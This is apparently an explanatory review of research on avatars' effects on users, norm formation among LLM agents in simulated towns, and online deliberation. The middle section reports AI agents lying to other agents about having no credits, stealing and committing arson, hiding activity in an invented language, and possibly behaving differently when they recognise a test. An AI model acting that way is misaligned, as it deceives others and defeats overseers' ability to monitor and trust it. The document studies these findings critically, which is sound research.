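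In a second experiment, 50 students bargained over a hypothetical $100 using avatars that were taller or shorter than the other person's. One side proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, both got nothing. In *Conducting online virtual environment experiments with uncompensated, unsupervised samples*, Huber and Gajos (2020) repeated this experiment online with 1,334 unpaid volunteers playing against computer-controlled opponents.

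| | Original, short | Original, tall | Repeat, short | Repeat, tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept for self, first proposal** | $55 | $54 | $63 | $68 |
| **Kept for self, second proposal** | $52 | $61 | $63 | $68 |
| **Accepted an unfair final offer** | 72% | 38% | 24% | 19% |

In both experiments, taller participants kept more money in their second proposal. In the original, taller and shorter students also differed sharply in whether they accepted an unfair offer, but in the repeat this difference was small and not statistically significant.

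One way to compare the results is Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the second proposal, *d* was 1.23 in the original experiment, so about 89 percent of the short participants kept less than the average tall participant. Huber and Gajos report a *d* of 0.34, which lowers that figure to 63 percent. Even 0.34 may be too high, because with so many volunteers, an effect of that size should have produced a much larger test statistic than the one they report. Their test statistic corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.1 if the two groups were roughly equal in size.

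The repeat also tested something slightly different, because volunteers saw an unusually large or small opponent instead of their own avatars. The researchers expected them to infer their own height from the opponent's size. Somebody who bargains harder with a small opponent may feel tall, as the researchers intended, or may simply find the opponent easy to push around. Probably few volunteers were deeply immersed, since only 27 of the 1,645 people who completed this experiment or a companion one about mazes wore a headset.

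Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give steadier estimates. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, by Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025), cites one that found an average correlation between 0.22 and 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.24 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5, less than half of what the original height experiment found, and means that the avatar's appearance accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in what the experimenters measured. *A new meta-analysis of the Proteus effect*, by Beyea, Ratan and colleagues, pooled 56 experiments and found almost the same average, 0.23, with stronger effects in virtual reality than on flat screens.

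The true average is probably somewhat lower. Among the 46 experiments in the earlier meta-analysis, smaller ones tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers leave small studies with weak results unpublished. A standard correction for this reduces the average to 0.18. Participants may also guess what an experiment is about. Someone who has just spent a minute looking at a handsome avatar in a mirror might suspect that the avatar's looks matter.

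Bailenson and colleagues nevertheless count the influence of avatars on their users, known as the Proteus effect, among the five most dependable findings in virtual reality research. Bailenson helped discover the effect and is not a neutral judge, although the team also consulted 11 other established researchers about which findings to include. Two meta-analyses with similar averages are better evidence than expert opinion, and they make the effect hard to dismiss altogether.

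Researchers continue to find new ways that avatars affect their users. Kocur, Noack and colleagues (2024), in *Physiological and Perceptual Effects of Avatars' Muscularity while Rowing in Virtual Reality*, concluded that an avatar's muscularity can affect its user's body during exercise, although the difference in how hard the rowing felt was not significant. *LUIDA* (2025) describes a rerun of a 2013 drumming experiment. Participants drummed for four minutes with a transparent avatar, then for four more as either a light-skinned man in a suit or a dark-skinned man in casual clothes. Because skin colour and clothing change together, this design cannot show which of them affects the drumming.

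### Why behaviour for a few minutes is not a value

A student with a tall avatar who keeps $61 instead of $52 may only have felt bolder for a few minutes, without coming to believe that taking more is good. To count as a change in values, the difference should last after the student stops using the avatar, appear in other situations, and affect what the student thinks is right as well as what they do. Very few experiments test for this. Of the 46 in the earlier meta-analysis, only five measured behaviour after participants had stopped using the avatar.

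The leading explanations of the Proteus effect also assume that participants act on beliefs they already hold. In the self-perception explanation, people observe their avatar and infer how someone like that would feel and act. In the priming explanation, the avatar's appearance brings a stereotype to mind, and people act on it without noticing. Under either explanation, a student with a tall avatar bargains harder because they already associate height with confidence. A participant who drums more freely in casual clothes may likewise be acting on an existing stereotype about who drums freely.

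Self-perception theory suggests how a virtual world could change values over time. If people learn what they care about partly by watching what they do, then someone who plays a healer every night for five years may gradually conclude that she is a caring person and begin to act like one elsewhere. This is plausible, but a four-minute session cannot test it. The experiments also assign avatars at random, whereas residents of most virtual worlds choose their own. If kind people tend to choose healers, kindness will be correlated with playing a healer even if the role has no effect on players' values.

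The most promising evidence of a deeper change comes from experiments in which people see the world from someone else's position. In several, light-skinned participants who occupied a dark-skinned virtual body showed less implicit racial bias afterwards, and in one the reduction lasted at least a week. However, tests of implicit bias typically measure how quickly people link words and faces, so a lower score does not establish that someone cares more about equality. Bailenson and colleagues report that the effects of such exercises on empathy depend on the context and that evidence over longer periods has been lacking, although they cite one exception. In *The Proteus Effect*, a review of research on avatars, Jacquemin, Gräf and Shayan (2025) likewise list the long-term psychological and social consequences of avatars as a subject for future work.

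### Following the same players over time

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can measure conversion directly. In *Groups and Goblins*, Williams followed people for a month to see how an online game affected their social and civic lives. Their global outlook improved, as did some aspects of online community. But some kinds of existing friendship weakened, the most social players became more insular, and people spent less time with others face to face, which Williams calls "cocooning". Family relations and time spent on news did not change.

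Of these results, the improved outlook is the closest to a change in values. In the same month, players took more interest in the wider world and saw less of the people around them, so the game did not simply make them more open or more withdrawn. A month is too short to tell whether either change would last. Some of the drop in face-to-face contact could have been due to the game's novelty, and might have reversed once players tired of it.

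Williams and Marko Skoric used a similar approach to study aggression, in what the University of Illinois described as the first longitudinal study of the question in a game. They found no substantial increase in aggression from playing a violent online game, but Williams warned against strong predictions about long-term effects until researchers had done more long-term studies. Experiments that measure aggression a few minutes after play cannot show whether a change lasts, just as a bargaining session cannot show a lasting change in greed.

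Later research has focused more on players' relationships. *Massively multiplayer online games and social capital*, a 2025 systematic review by Scheifer and Samuel, covers 22 studies of social capital, the help and information people can get through those they know. "Bridging" capital comes from loose ties among different kinds of people, and "bonding" capital from close ties, usually among similar people. Those who played in organised groups, were involved in the game and belonged to its community tended to have more social capital, while those who simply played for more hours tended to have less.

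Scheifer and Samuel conclude that these benefits have high potential to transfer to offline life, though they found that few of the studies examined offline social capital. They acknowledge that sociable people can gain more social capital from the same games, so part of the relationship may reflect who joins a guild rather than how the guild affects them. Players can also gain friends without changing their values, as when someone who has always valued loyalty joins a guild and finds people to be loyal to. The review leaves out social worlds such as Second Life.

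Other research tracks individual players but measures different outcomes. *Proteus effect avatar profiles* assessed symptoms of gaming disorder and physical activity in 571 gamers over time. Players who were more strongly influenced by their avatars had more symptoms, but their activity levels did not differ. These findings are informative about health, but they don't show whether the players' values changed. A player can lose control over how much he plays without caring any less about his family or his job, and he may feel miserable because he still cares about them.

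### The study that would settle more

None of these studies measures conversion, exit and entry together for a value such as concern for strangers. A host could make this possible by opening several servers with the same code and assigning new accounts to them at random. Experienced volunteers could welcome and help beginners on only some of the servers. Researchers would ask participants the same questions about their values before they entered, after a month, after six months and then every year.

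Researchers would also need to measure Bicchieri's two expectations, about what other residents do and what they approve of. If residents of the helpful servers expected more help from one another but did not themselves think that helping mattered more, the servers would have changed a norm but not their residents' values. To check whether a change extended beyond the game, researchers could give every participant a small payment and let them donate part of it to a stranger with no connection to the game.

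The comparison must include everyone who received an account, even those who quit. Suppose people on the helpful and the ordinary servers both start with an average concern for strangers of 6.0, and nobody's values change. If the kindest people leave the ordinary servers because nobody helps them, those who remain might average 5.0, while residents of the helpful servers still average 6.0. A researcher who surveyed only the remaining residents would report that the helpful servers had made people kinder, even though the entire difference came from who quit.

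Tracking down people who leave is difficult but not impossible. Ducheneaut and colleagues describe how software can monitor study participants' characters and alert researchers when one leaves a guild or joins another. An interviewer could then ask why while the player still remembers. The larger problem is how many people would leave the study's virtual world altogether. Researchers who hoped to observe years of residence would have to recruit far more people than they expected to keep, and pay many of them to answer questions about a game they no longer played.

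## What norms form when the residents are AI agents?

Few hosts will ever randomly assign thousands of people to identical servers and follow them for years. Researchers can approximate this experiment with AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions over time. Researchers can restart the same world as often as they like, set each agent's initial memories, and swap one model for another while keeping everything else the same. But language models have learned from a vast amount of text about villages, parliaments and psychology experiments, so agents that hold an election may only be imitating what they learned from that text.

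In Project Sid, a 2024 experiment, the company Altera put large groups of AI agents into Minecraft, where they took up occupations, voted on taxes and spread a religion. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, point out that the simulation lasted only four hours, or 12 days of game time, and used models from a single company. That was long enough for agents to fill roles that people would recognise, but too short to show whether a custom would outlast the agents who started it. Using one company's models also left it unclear whether a different model would have produced a different society.

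### How agents settle on a convention

A much simpler experiment shows more about how a convention forms, because each agent makes only one kind of decision. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play the naming game. In the standard version, 24 agents run on the same language model. A program picks two of them at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they don't, both lose 50. Each agent then learns its partner's choice. An agent starts with no memory and later remembers its last five encounters, including both choices and the points. It is instructed to collect as many points as it can but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group, so no agent is trying to bring about general agreement.

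Suppose agents can choose only Q or M, and both lose points when an agent that chose Q meets one that chose M. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 switched letters after 97 percent of failed first encounters and kept their letter after 99 percent of successful ones, so the two agents will probably swap letters before they meet anyone else. If M is slightly more common in the group, agents playing M match more often and keep their letter, while agents playing Q fail more often and switch to M, until everybody plays M.

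When agents had ten letters to choose from, groups running on three of the four models tested agreed on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups running on the fourth model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

In Bicchieri's terms this is a convention, like driving on one side of the road. An agent that expects its partner to choose M does best by choosing M too, and it has no way to punish a partner that doesn't. The experiment therefore does not show that agents could sustain a norm that requires each of them to give something up, such as sparing beginners.

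Researchers can restart an experiment with AI agents to see whether the same convention forms again, which nobody can do with EverQuest's loot systems. Ashery and colleagues repeated the ten-letter game 40 times with each of two models, and fewer times with the other two. The agents settled on different letters in different runs, so chance played a part. But they settled on some letters far more often than others, although every letter would have worked equally well.

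### A preference that the first choice does not reveal

Individual agents may prefer some letters to others. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups reliably settled on A because nearly every agent picked A on its first move. Individual preference does not explain other cases. When offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to half to be chance, yet groups of these agents came to favour M.

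The preference appears once agents have had a couple of encounters.

| What a Llama 3.1 agent remembers | Probability that it now chooses M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One encounter (average of the four possible outcomes) | 48.7% |
| Two encounters (average of the eight likeliest histories) | 56.3% |
| It played Q, then M, and failed to match both times | 54.9% |
| It played M, then Q, and failed to match both times | 84.8% |

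The last two histories are identical except that M and Q are swapped. If the agent treated the letters alike, it would choose M after one history as often as it chose Q after the other, and the two percentages would add up to 100. They add up to about 140, so the agent favours M. Once some agents lean towards M, others have more successful encounters with it, and the group converges on M.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can acquire a bias that its members do not have when tested alone. This is true of members with no memory, but the table describes how a single agent responds to a particular history, so a researcher could detect the same bias by giving one agent an invented past. The bias was therefore in the model from the start, and interaction supplied the histories that brought it out. Testing only a model's first response will still miss preferences that appear after it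 has interacted with others.

### How many dissenters does it take?

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95 percent of recent encounters ended in a match.

The committed group needed to change a group's letter ranged from 2 percent of the population with Llama 3 to 67 percent with Llama 2. Llama 3 played in groups of 48, so 2 percent was a single agent. With Llama 2, it took 16 of 24 agents, a majority. Groups gave up a letter much more easily if they had been less likely to choose it originally, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned that letter without any dissenters. In Bicchieri's game with two stable states, one state may likewise be far easier to leave than the other.

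The two extremes come from different conditions, since the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters and the others five. An agent with a shorter memory forgets the old convention sooner, which probably makes it easier to convert. Even so, the results do not support a single threshold for all groups. Ashery and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which about 25 percent of a human group was enough, and observations outside the laboratory that range from 0.3 to 40 percent.

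Dissenters also have an easier time in the naming game than in most virtual worlds. Twixt, the hero who kept breaking the customs of City of Heroes, was a committed minority of one, and the other players threatened him and shut him out. Agents in the naming game can't threaten or exclude a dissenter. They can only lose points when their choice doesn't match the dissenter's, and then decide whether to copy it.

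### Five towns under the same laws

Emergence AI built a virtual world closer to LambdaMOO. Akkil and colleagues describe a study in which the company ran five copies of a town for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four towns used a single model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The fifth used a mix of the four.

Every town had more than 40 locations and the same ten characters, such as a conflict mediator, a resource strategist and a "community anchor". The agents kept diaries, memories and a record of their relationships. Each had to keep up its energy or die, and recharging cost credits. Agents earned credits mainly by persuading the others to vote them a grant. Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed if 70 percent of the agents approved. Laws could change the constitution, create a new agent or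 remove an existing one.

Under the instructions, violence and theft were crimes, but the code let agents punch one another, steal credits and burn down buildings. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) notes that these had no effect. Any enforcement therefore had to come from the agents themselves.

The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's web page, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues. A crime here is a punch, theft or arson that succeeded.

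| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

News reports such as Fortune's (2026) repeated the crime counts, but the figure for the mixed town is doubtful because Akkil and colleagues count only 237 violations there. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, without saying how many, and report only one run of each. They say the broad outcome was the same every time but the numbers varied. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town for 79 runs with Grok agents. They found large differences between runs with identical rules, and punishing the main offender did not change its behaviour.

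Comparing the totals directly is also misleading. Grok's town lasted only about four days, so it had roughly 46 crimes a day, the same as Gemini's. All of Grok's agents died while all of Gemini's survived, so the crime rate alone cannot explain the collapse. GPT-5-mini's agents broke few laws because they did little at all. They cast no votes, neglected to keep themselves alive, and were all dead within seven days.

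### Where did the towns' norms come from?

Claude's town looks most like a society with norms. Its agents passed a dozen measures on the first day and never committed a crime, but they probably brought this restraint with them from training, much as people brought the habit of keeping their distance from one another into Second Life. They obeyed the laws from the beginning without enforcement, so they did not need to develop a norm against stealing.

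Akkil and colleagues classify this town as "stable deliberative governance", though its agents cast 98 percent of their 332 votes in favour. By the researchers' own scale, anything above 85 percent suggests a rubber stamp. The voting rules may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, and the 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each, so most seem to have passed without needing votes from the other three agents. Ten copies of one model are also likely to agree for the same reasons, so their votes are not ten separate judgements.

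The agents' instructions explain much of what they voted for. In Claude's town, the resource strategist, Flora, proposed one of the first laws, a tax on inactive agents. According to Flora's instructions, the economy should punish inaction, and under the constitution that the researchers supplied, stagnation was already a breach of the social contract. In the mixed town, the community anchor, Lovely, built a brick monument to agents that had died. Lovely's instructions were to preserve shared history and create rituals, although Akkil and colleagues present the monument as the kind of constructive behaviour that short tests cannot reveal.

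The instructions encouraged crime as well. Agents needed "influence", which they could gain by writing good blog posts or by physically dominating others, although the next sentence described violence as criminal. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". The experiment therefore tests whether a model obeys a prohibition when its other instructions give it a reason not to. This is useful to know because people will give real agents conflicting instructions too, but it doesn't show agents inventing violence for themselves.

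Claude's agents committed no crimes, but some of them lied. In the confirmed cases, agents typically told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, while the town's accounts showed that they had credits. The researchers found 18 such messages in Claude's town, more than in any other. This count overstates the number of separate lies, because an agent that sent the same plea to five others added five to the total. The 18 messages, along with 11 more from declared experiments in deception, came from about six episodes.

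### Did bad company corrupt the Claude agents?

Claude agents did commit crimes in the mixed town. From this, Emergence AI argues that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its neighbours, so nobody can establish that an agent is safe by testing it alone.

Only one of the town's two Claude agents, Kade, broke the law. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned down Kade's home twice and burned the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other offences in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues count all three acts as violations, but their own definition of crime excludes threats, which leaves two thefts.

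Kade may have picked up the habits of a violent town, but its thefts look at least as much like punishment, because it stole only from the agent that had burned its home, in a place where the police did nothing. The Pardus logs were ambiguous in the same way, since a bounty on a bully counted as a hostile act. One episode in one run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The case for contagion would be much stronger if Kade had gone on to rob agents that hadn't harmed it.

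Akkil and colleagues also see influence in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed one. They attribute the drop to more law-abiding neighbours. But all ten characters ran on Grok in the first town, and only three did in the second. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both.

Character and circumstances mattered, because agents running on the same model behaved very differently. Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three, although its instructions as conflict mediator were to manufacture conflict.

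Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. The company's web page has a simpler explanation: seven of the ten agents had died. One of them, Mira, had cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In the terms used earlier, the levelling off looks more like exit than conversion.

### Newer models and private languages

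The researchers chose their models partly for cost, and three of the four were small, cheap versions labelled "Fast", "Flash" and "mini". The fourth, Claude Sonnet, is not its maker's smallest model, so the contrast between the towns may partly reflect differences in the models' ability. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

Emergence AI has since run a second experiment, in which seven identical worlds ran for 16 days using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to 杨 in *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents also developed a language that human observers found hard to understand, and tried to conceal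 their activities. The report does not identify the model versions or break the results down by world, so it does not show whether newer models would have kept better order in the original town.

Saving effort, as well as concealment, can lead agents to develop a language that people cannot follow. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages when they had a tight budget and a chance to review each round afterwards. Their text had an average perplexity of 1,700, compared with 320 for agents that had a generous budget and no reviews. Perplexity is higher the worse a model of English predicts a text. The languages had a grammar, and agents could correctly interpret forms they had never seen.

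Weaker models such as Llama 3.3 did not invent languages even under pressure. But they could learn an existing one by watching others use it, without seeing definitions, and they asked what particular expressions meant. A community of agents could therefore pass on a custom to newcomers that would never have created it themselves, much as EverQuest's points systems spread to guilds that had never fought a dragon.

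### Do agents behave differently because they recognise the experiment?

Many researchers use societies of agents to learn about people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined how well such studies support their conclusions. It covers 576 studies from 350 papers and applies six tests, whose initials form the name:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies.
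- **Memory:** they retain and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions do not dictate the result.
- **Unawareness:** the agents cannot tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory.

The audit found that 91.1 percent of the studies failed at least one test, and only 14 studies passed all six. When the auditors showed the instructions to six recent models and asked what the experiment was for, the models answered correctly in 65.2 percent of cases, compared with 50.8 percent for older models in a pilot. The auditors infer that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the pilot covered only 39 papers.

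A model that can guess an experiment's purpose when asked may not think about it while playing. In one case, there is direct evidence that agents did think about it. A theory in social psychology predicts that groups of three will drift towards "balanced" patterns of friendship and enmity, such as the enemy of my enemy being my friend. Agents that saw the full list of who liked whom often cited this theory in their reasoning before deciding whom to befriend.

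The auditors reran that experiment and four others under stricter conditions. When agents had to infer each other's loyalties from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 percent. The original instructions in a fake news study told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 percent. Agents passing a message along a chain distorted it faster when they weren't told to be accurate. Agents also followed the majority less when they had to infer its opinion from a discussion instead of reading a count. In the fifth experiment, a few agents still became far more popular than the rest, whether agents could see how many friends others had or only talked to them.

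The audit's summary that group effects "often vanish or reverse" overstates these results, since a third of the agents still believed the fake news. In the balance experiment, hiding the list of friends and enemies made the theory harder to recognise, but it also removed information the agents needed to take sides. People usually know who their friends' enemies are, so hiding the list does not obviously make the experiment more realistic.

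The tests nevertheless help identify the weak point of experiments like Emergence AI's. Among the few studies of open-ended agent societies that the auditors could assess, 87.5 percent passed the test of unawareness but only 37.5 percent passed the test of minimal control. In a town with more than a hundred possible actions, agents are less likely to guess what the researchers are looking for, but their instructions often steer them towards it. Among studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge, 40 percent passed the test of unawareness and 60 percent passed the test of minimal control.

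### Small changes in wording

An experiment can pass all these tests and still depend on a seemingly trivial choice, such as the format of a prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example of the two veterans. They described each agent as a strategic player who wants a high score, and wrote this description as a plain paragraph, a list or a table. They also varied how they presented the game and the agent's memory of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference each kind of change made to the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

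| Model | Format of the character | Framing of the game | Format of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the largest are very large. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98 percent of the time when their character was described in a paragraph and 23 percent when it was described in a list. A researcher who happened to use paragraphs would have concluded that these agents almost always cooperate.

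Agents were usually more sensitive to format when they played each other. When GPT-5.2 played against simple programs with fixed strategies, the same change of format shifted cooperation by an average of only 27 points. Two agents can provoke each other, so a slightly greater readiness to betray may lead to retaliation and then to a breakdown in cooperation. DeepSeek's agents, however, were a little less sensitive when playing each other.

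In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the same team argues that the strength of a claim should depend on how many such variations it has survived. A simulation used only to suggest a hypothesis needs a modest check, but one used to recommend a policy needs a thorough check. Ashery and colleagues meet this standard fairly well, because they varied the number of agents, the number of letters and the wording, and the agents still converged. Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same instructions, which made the comparison between models fair for those instructions, but a different layout might have changed which town was the most violent.

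### Evidence about agents, not people

Much of this criticism concerns claims about people. The PIMMUR audit explicitly excludes studies that aim only to describe how AI societies behave. In those studies, it does not matter whether agents resemble people. Identical agents are not necessarily a flaw either, since a company may well deploy thousands of copies of one model.

The naming-game results hold up best as evidence about agents. The agents may well have recognised the game, but that would not explain why M beat Q. Four models converged in repeated runs, and the mechanism needs little more than a tendency to keep what works and drop what fails. The sizes of the committed minorities are less likely to hold generally, because they differed so much between the four models, which are now old. They also don't show how many people it would take to change a norm in a human community.

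Emergence AI's towns support the narrower conclusion that models given the same laws and temptations can behave very differently, and that obeying the law does not guarantee honesty. The claim that Claude agents learned crime from their neighbours rests on one quarrel. The towns may also be a poor guide to how agents will act outside a laboratory, because an agent may obey the law in a town it believes is a test and break it elsewhere.

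None of this yet shows that agents hold norms in Bicchieri's full sense, since crime counts record what agents did but not what they expected of one another. Those expectations are easier to investigate in agents than in people. A researcher could pause a town, copy an agent and ask the copy how many of its neighbours steal and how many would disapprove of a thief, without the question affecting the original. If the copy's answers predicted the original's conduct, and changing the agent's expectations also changed what it did, the town would have a norm by the same standard that applies to a guild.

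## Does deliberation work when it is held online or in virtual reality?

LambdaMOO's political debates wore out many residents and favoured those with the most spare time. Organisers of formal deliberation try to avoid these problems by choosing the participants, giving them information and managing the discussion. They have moved much of this deliberation online, and a few have tried it with virtual reality headsets.

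### How researchers judge a deliberation

The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* describes deliberation as communication that aims to be inclusive, reasoned and respectful. To look for these qualities, researchers quiz participants before and after they deliberate to see what they learned, and measure how long each person speaks. They also often score transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how well speakers justify their claims, how they treat counterarguments and whether they try to build consensus.

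Researchers also ask participants for their opinions before and after the discussion. A change of opinion is harder to interpret than a better quiz score, because people may change sides after hearing a good argument or noticing that everyone else in the group disagrees with them. People can also listen and deliberate carefully without changing their opinions. To learn whether a change lasts, researchers have to ask again months later, once participants have gone back to their usual friends and news.

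### The deliberative poll

James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in 1988. As López Guardiola, Pardo Ríos and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Exploratory Study on the Feasibility of Conducting Deliberative Polling®*, organisers recruit a random sample of people from a population and survey their opinions. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small moderated groups and put questions to a panel of experts. They then answer a final survey in confidence. Nobody asks them to agree. The result is an estimate of what the whole population would think if everyone had the same chance to consider the issue.

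Selecting participants at random avoids LambdaMOO's reliance on whoever turned up to vote. Organisers can also survey a control group that does not deliberate. If support for a proposal rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants and from 50 to 54 percent in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 8 of the 12 points, and the rest probably comes from the news or from answering the survey twice.

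Flying a national sample to one place is expensive, so Stanford built a video platform moderated by software, which manages the queue of speakers, privately prompts quiet people to talk, and moves groups of about 8 to 15 people through an agenda. Its developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people had used it by 2025.

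### A poll about bullying in virtual worlds

In December 2022, Stanford and Meta, which owns Facebook, used this platform for a deliberative poll on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. More than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries took part over a weekend, in 23 languages. They considered 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against, while a control group of similar size only answered the surveys. The central question was how far platform owners should regulate members-only spaces, which people join by mutual consent and where they may want privacy.

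The figures below come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*. All the proposals concern members-only spaces, and all but the one about video concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment. "Creators" are the users who set up the spaces.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
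| Make creators take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Take action against creators | 57% | 67% |
| Make the spaces less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Warn users who enter | 76% | 85% |
| Ban creators from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the spaces | 39% | 43% |

Participants came to support more intervention, but not the harshest penalties. Their share of correct answers to the knowledge questions was also about ten percentage points higher. The shifts in opinion look smaller on the original 0-to-10 scale, where average support for video capture rose only from 6.8 to 7.3. Many of the new supporters may have moved from the middle of the scale to just above it. The lab's announcement gives no figures for the control group's opinions, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the change deliberation caused.

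The sample represented social media users, and probably few of them knew members-only virtual spaces well. This matters most for video capture. Many adults in VRChat use private rooms partly for privacy, so they would give up more by letting the owner record there than someone who has never visited one. A random sample of people who regularly use those rooms might have reached a different conclusion.

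### What Meta did with the result

In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta said it chose closed spaces as the forum's subject to get advice on products such as Horizon Worlds, its social virtual reality platform. On its page about the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta credits the forum with "a direct role" in one product change, the addition of mute assist to Horizon's creator tools. Mute assist automatically detects speech in public worlds.

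This is a modest response. The forum covered public spaces but was mainly about members-only ones, and participants wanted obligations on negligent creators as well as tools for willing ones. Meta's page does not mention video capture or a compulsory course. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta would have added mute assist without the forum. At the end of the poll, 79 percent of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Stanford later planned calls with participants in every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta and Stanford have kept holding forums, including one on AI wearables in November 2025.

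In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove Horizon Worlds from its Quest headsets, as the user AppleLovingIndividual (2026) recounts in a post on Meta's forum asking the company to keep it there. Two days later, after fans complained, Meta partly reversed the decision. According to Sunday Improv's blog post *In Defence of Meta Horizon Worlds*, existing virtual reality worlds will stay open for now, but all new development will be for mobile phones.

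### Video, text and meeting in person

The best comparison of formats comes from Finland. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten, either face to face, on Zoom with human moderators, or on a platform with automated moderation. Participants in all three formats learned about the issues, became less polarised and changed their opinions in the same direction. The amount of change differed slightly between formats, but Herne and Grönlund conclude that overall the format did not affect the outcome. If each format had the same number of people, it had only about 22 groups, so the trial could have missed small differences. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* quotes Herne as saying that automated moderation costs considerably less.

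A similar trial in Nepal used only audio. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there, despite greater technical difficulties.

The British foundation Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services between July and November 2025, half of them online, and randomly assigned 280 people to them. In *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, Nesta reports that attitudes shifted by similar amounts in both formats. Participants enjoyed meeting in person slightly more, rating it 9.26 out of 10 compared with 8.75 for meeting online. Nesta argues that because the trial could detect this gap, any difference it missed is probably smaller. That does not follow for the quality of deliberation, because participants rated it 4.76 out of 5 on average, which left almost no room for a better format to score higher. Nesta also offers to run such workshops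 for clients on the online platform it tested.

Text may do less than video to make people willing to talk again. *How Different Discussion Formats Shape Political Disagreement Between Citizens* describes an experiment in which researchers paired 946 Danes with someone of opposing political views and randomly assigned them to text chat or video. Hostile language was almost absent from both, but people who talked by video felt closer to their partners and were more willing to have such a discussion again. Even video may build weaker bonds than meeting in person. Gelauff and colleagues say that they have not managed to reproduce online the friendships that people form over coffee and shared meals.

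The Danish result is also relevant to anonymity, because people often blame faceless text for incivility. However, the participants had agreed to join a study, and each discussed a set topic with one other person. Gelauff and colleagues cite a 2015 review of online discussion more generally, which concluded that identifying participants makes discussion more rational and civil but may reduce participation and inclusion. They question how far this applies to platforms built for deliberation. None of these trials randomly assigned people to use real or invented names, so they do not settle the trade-off between civility and participation.

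### Headsets and avatars

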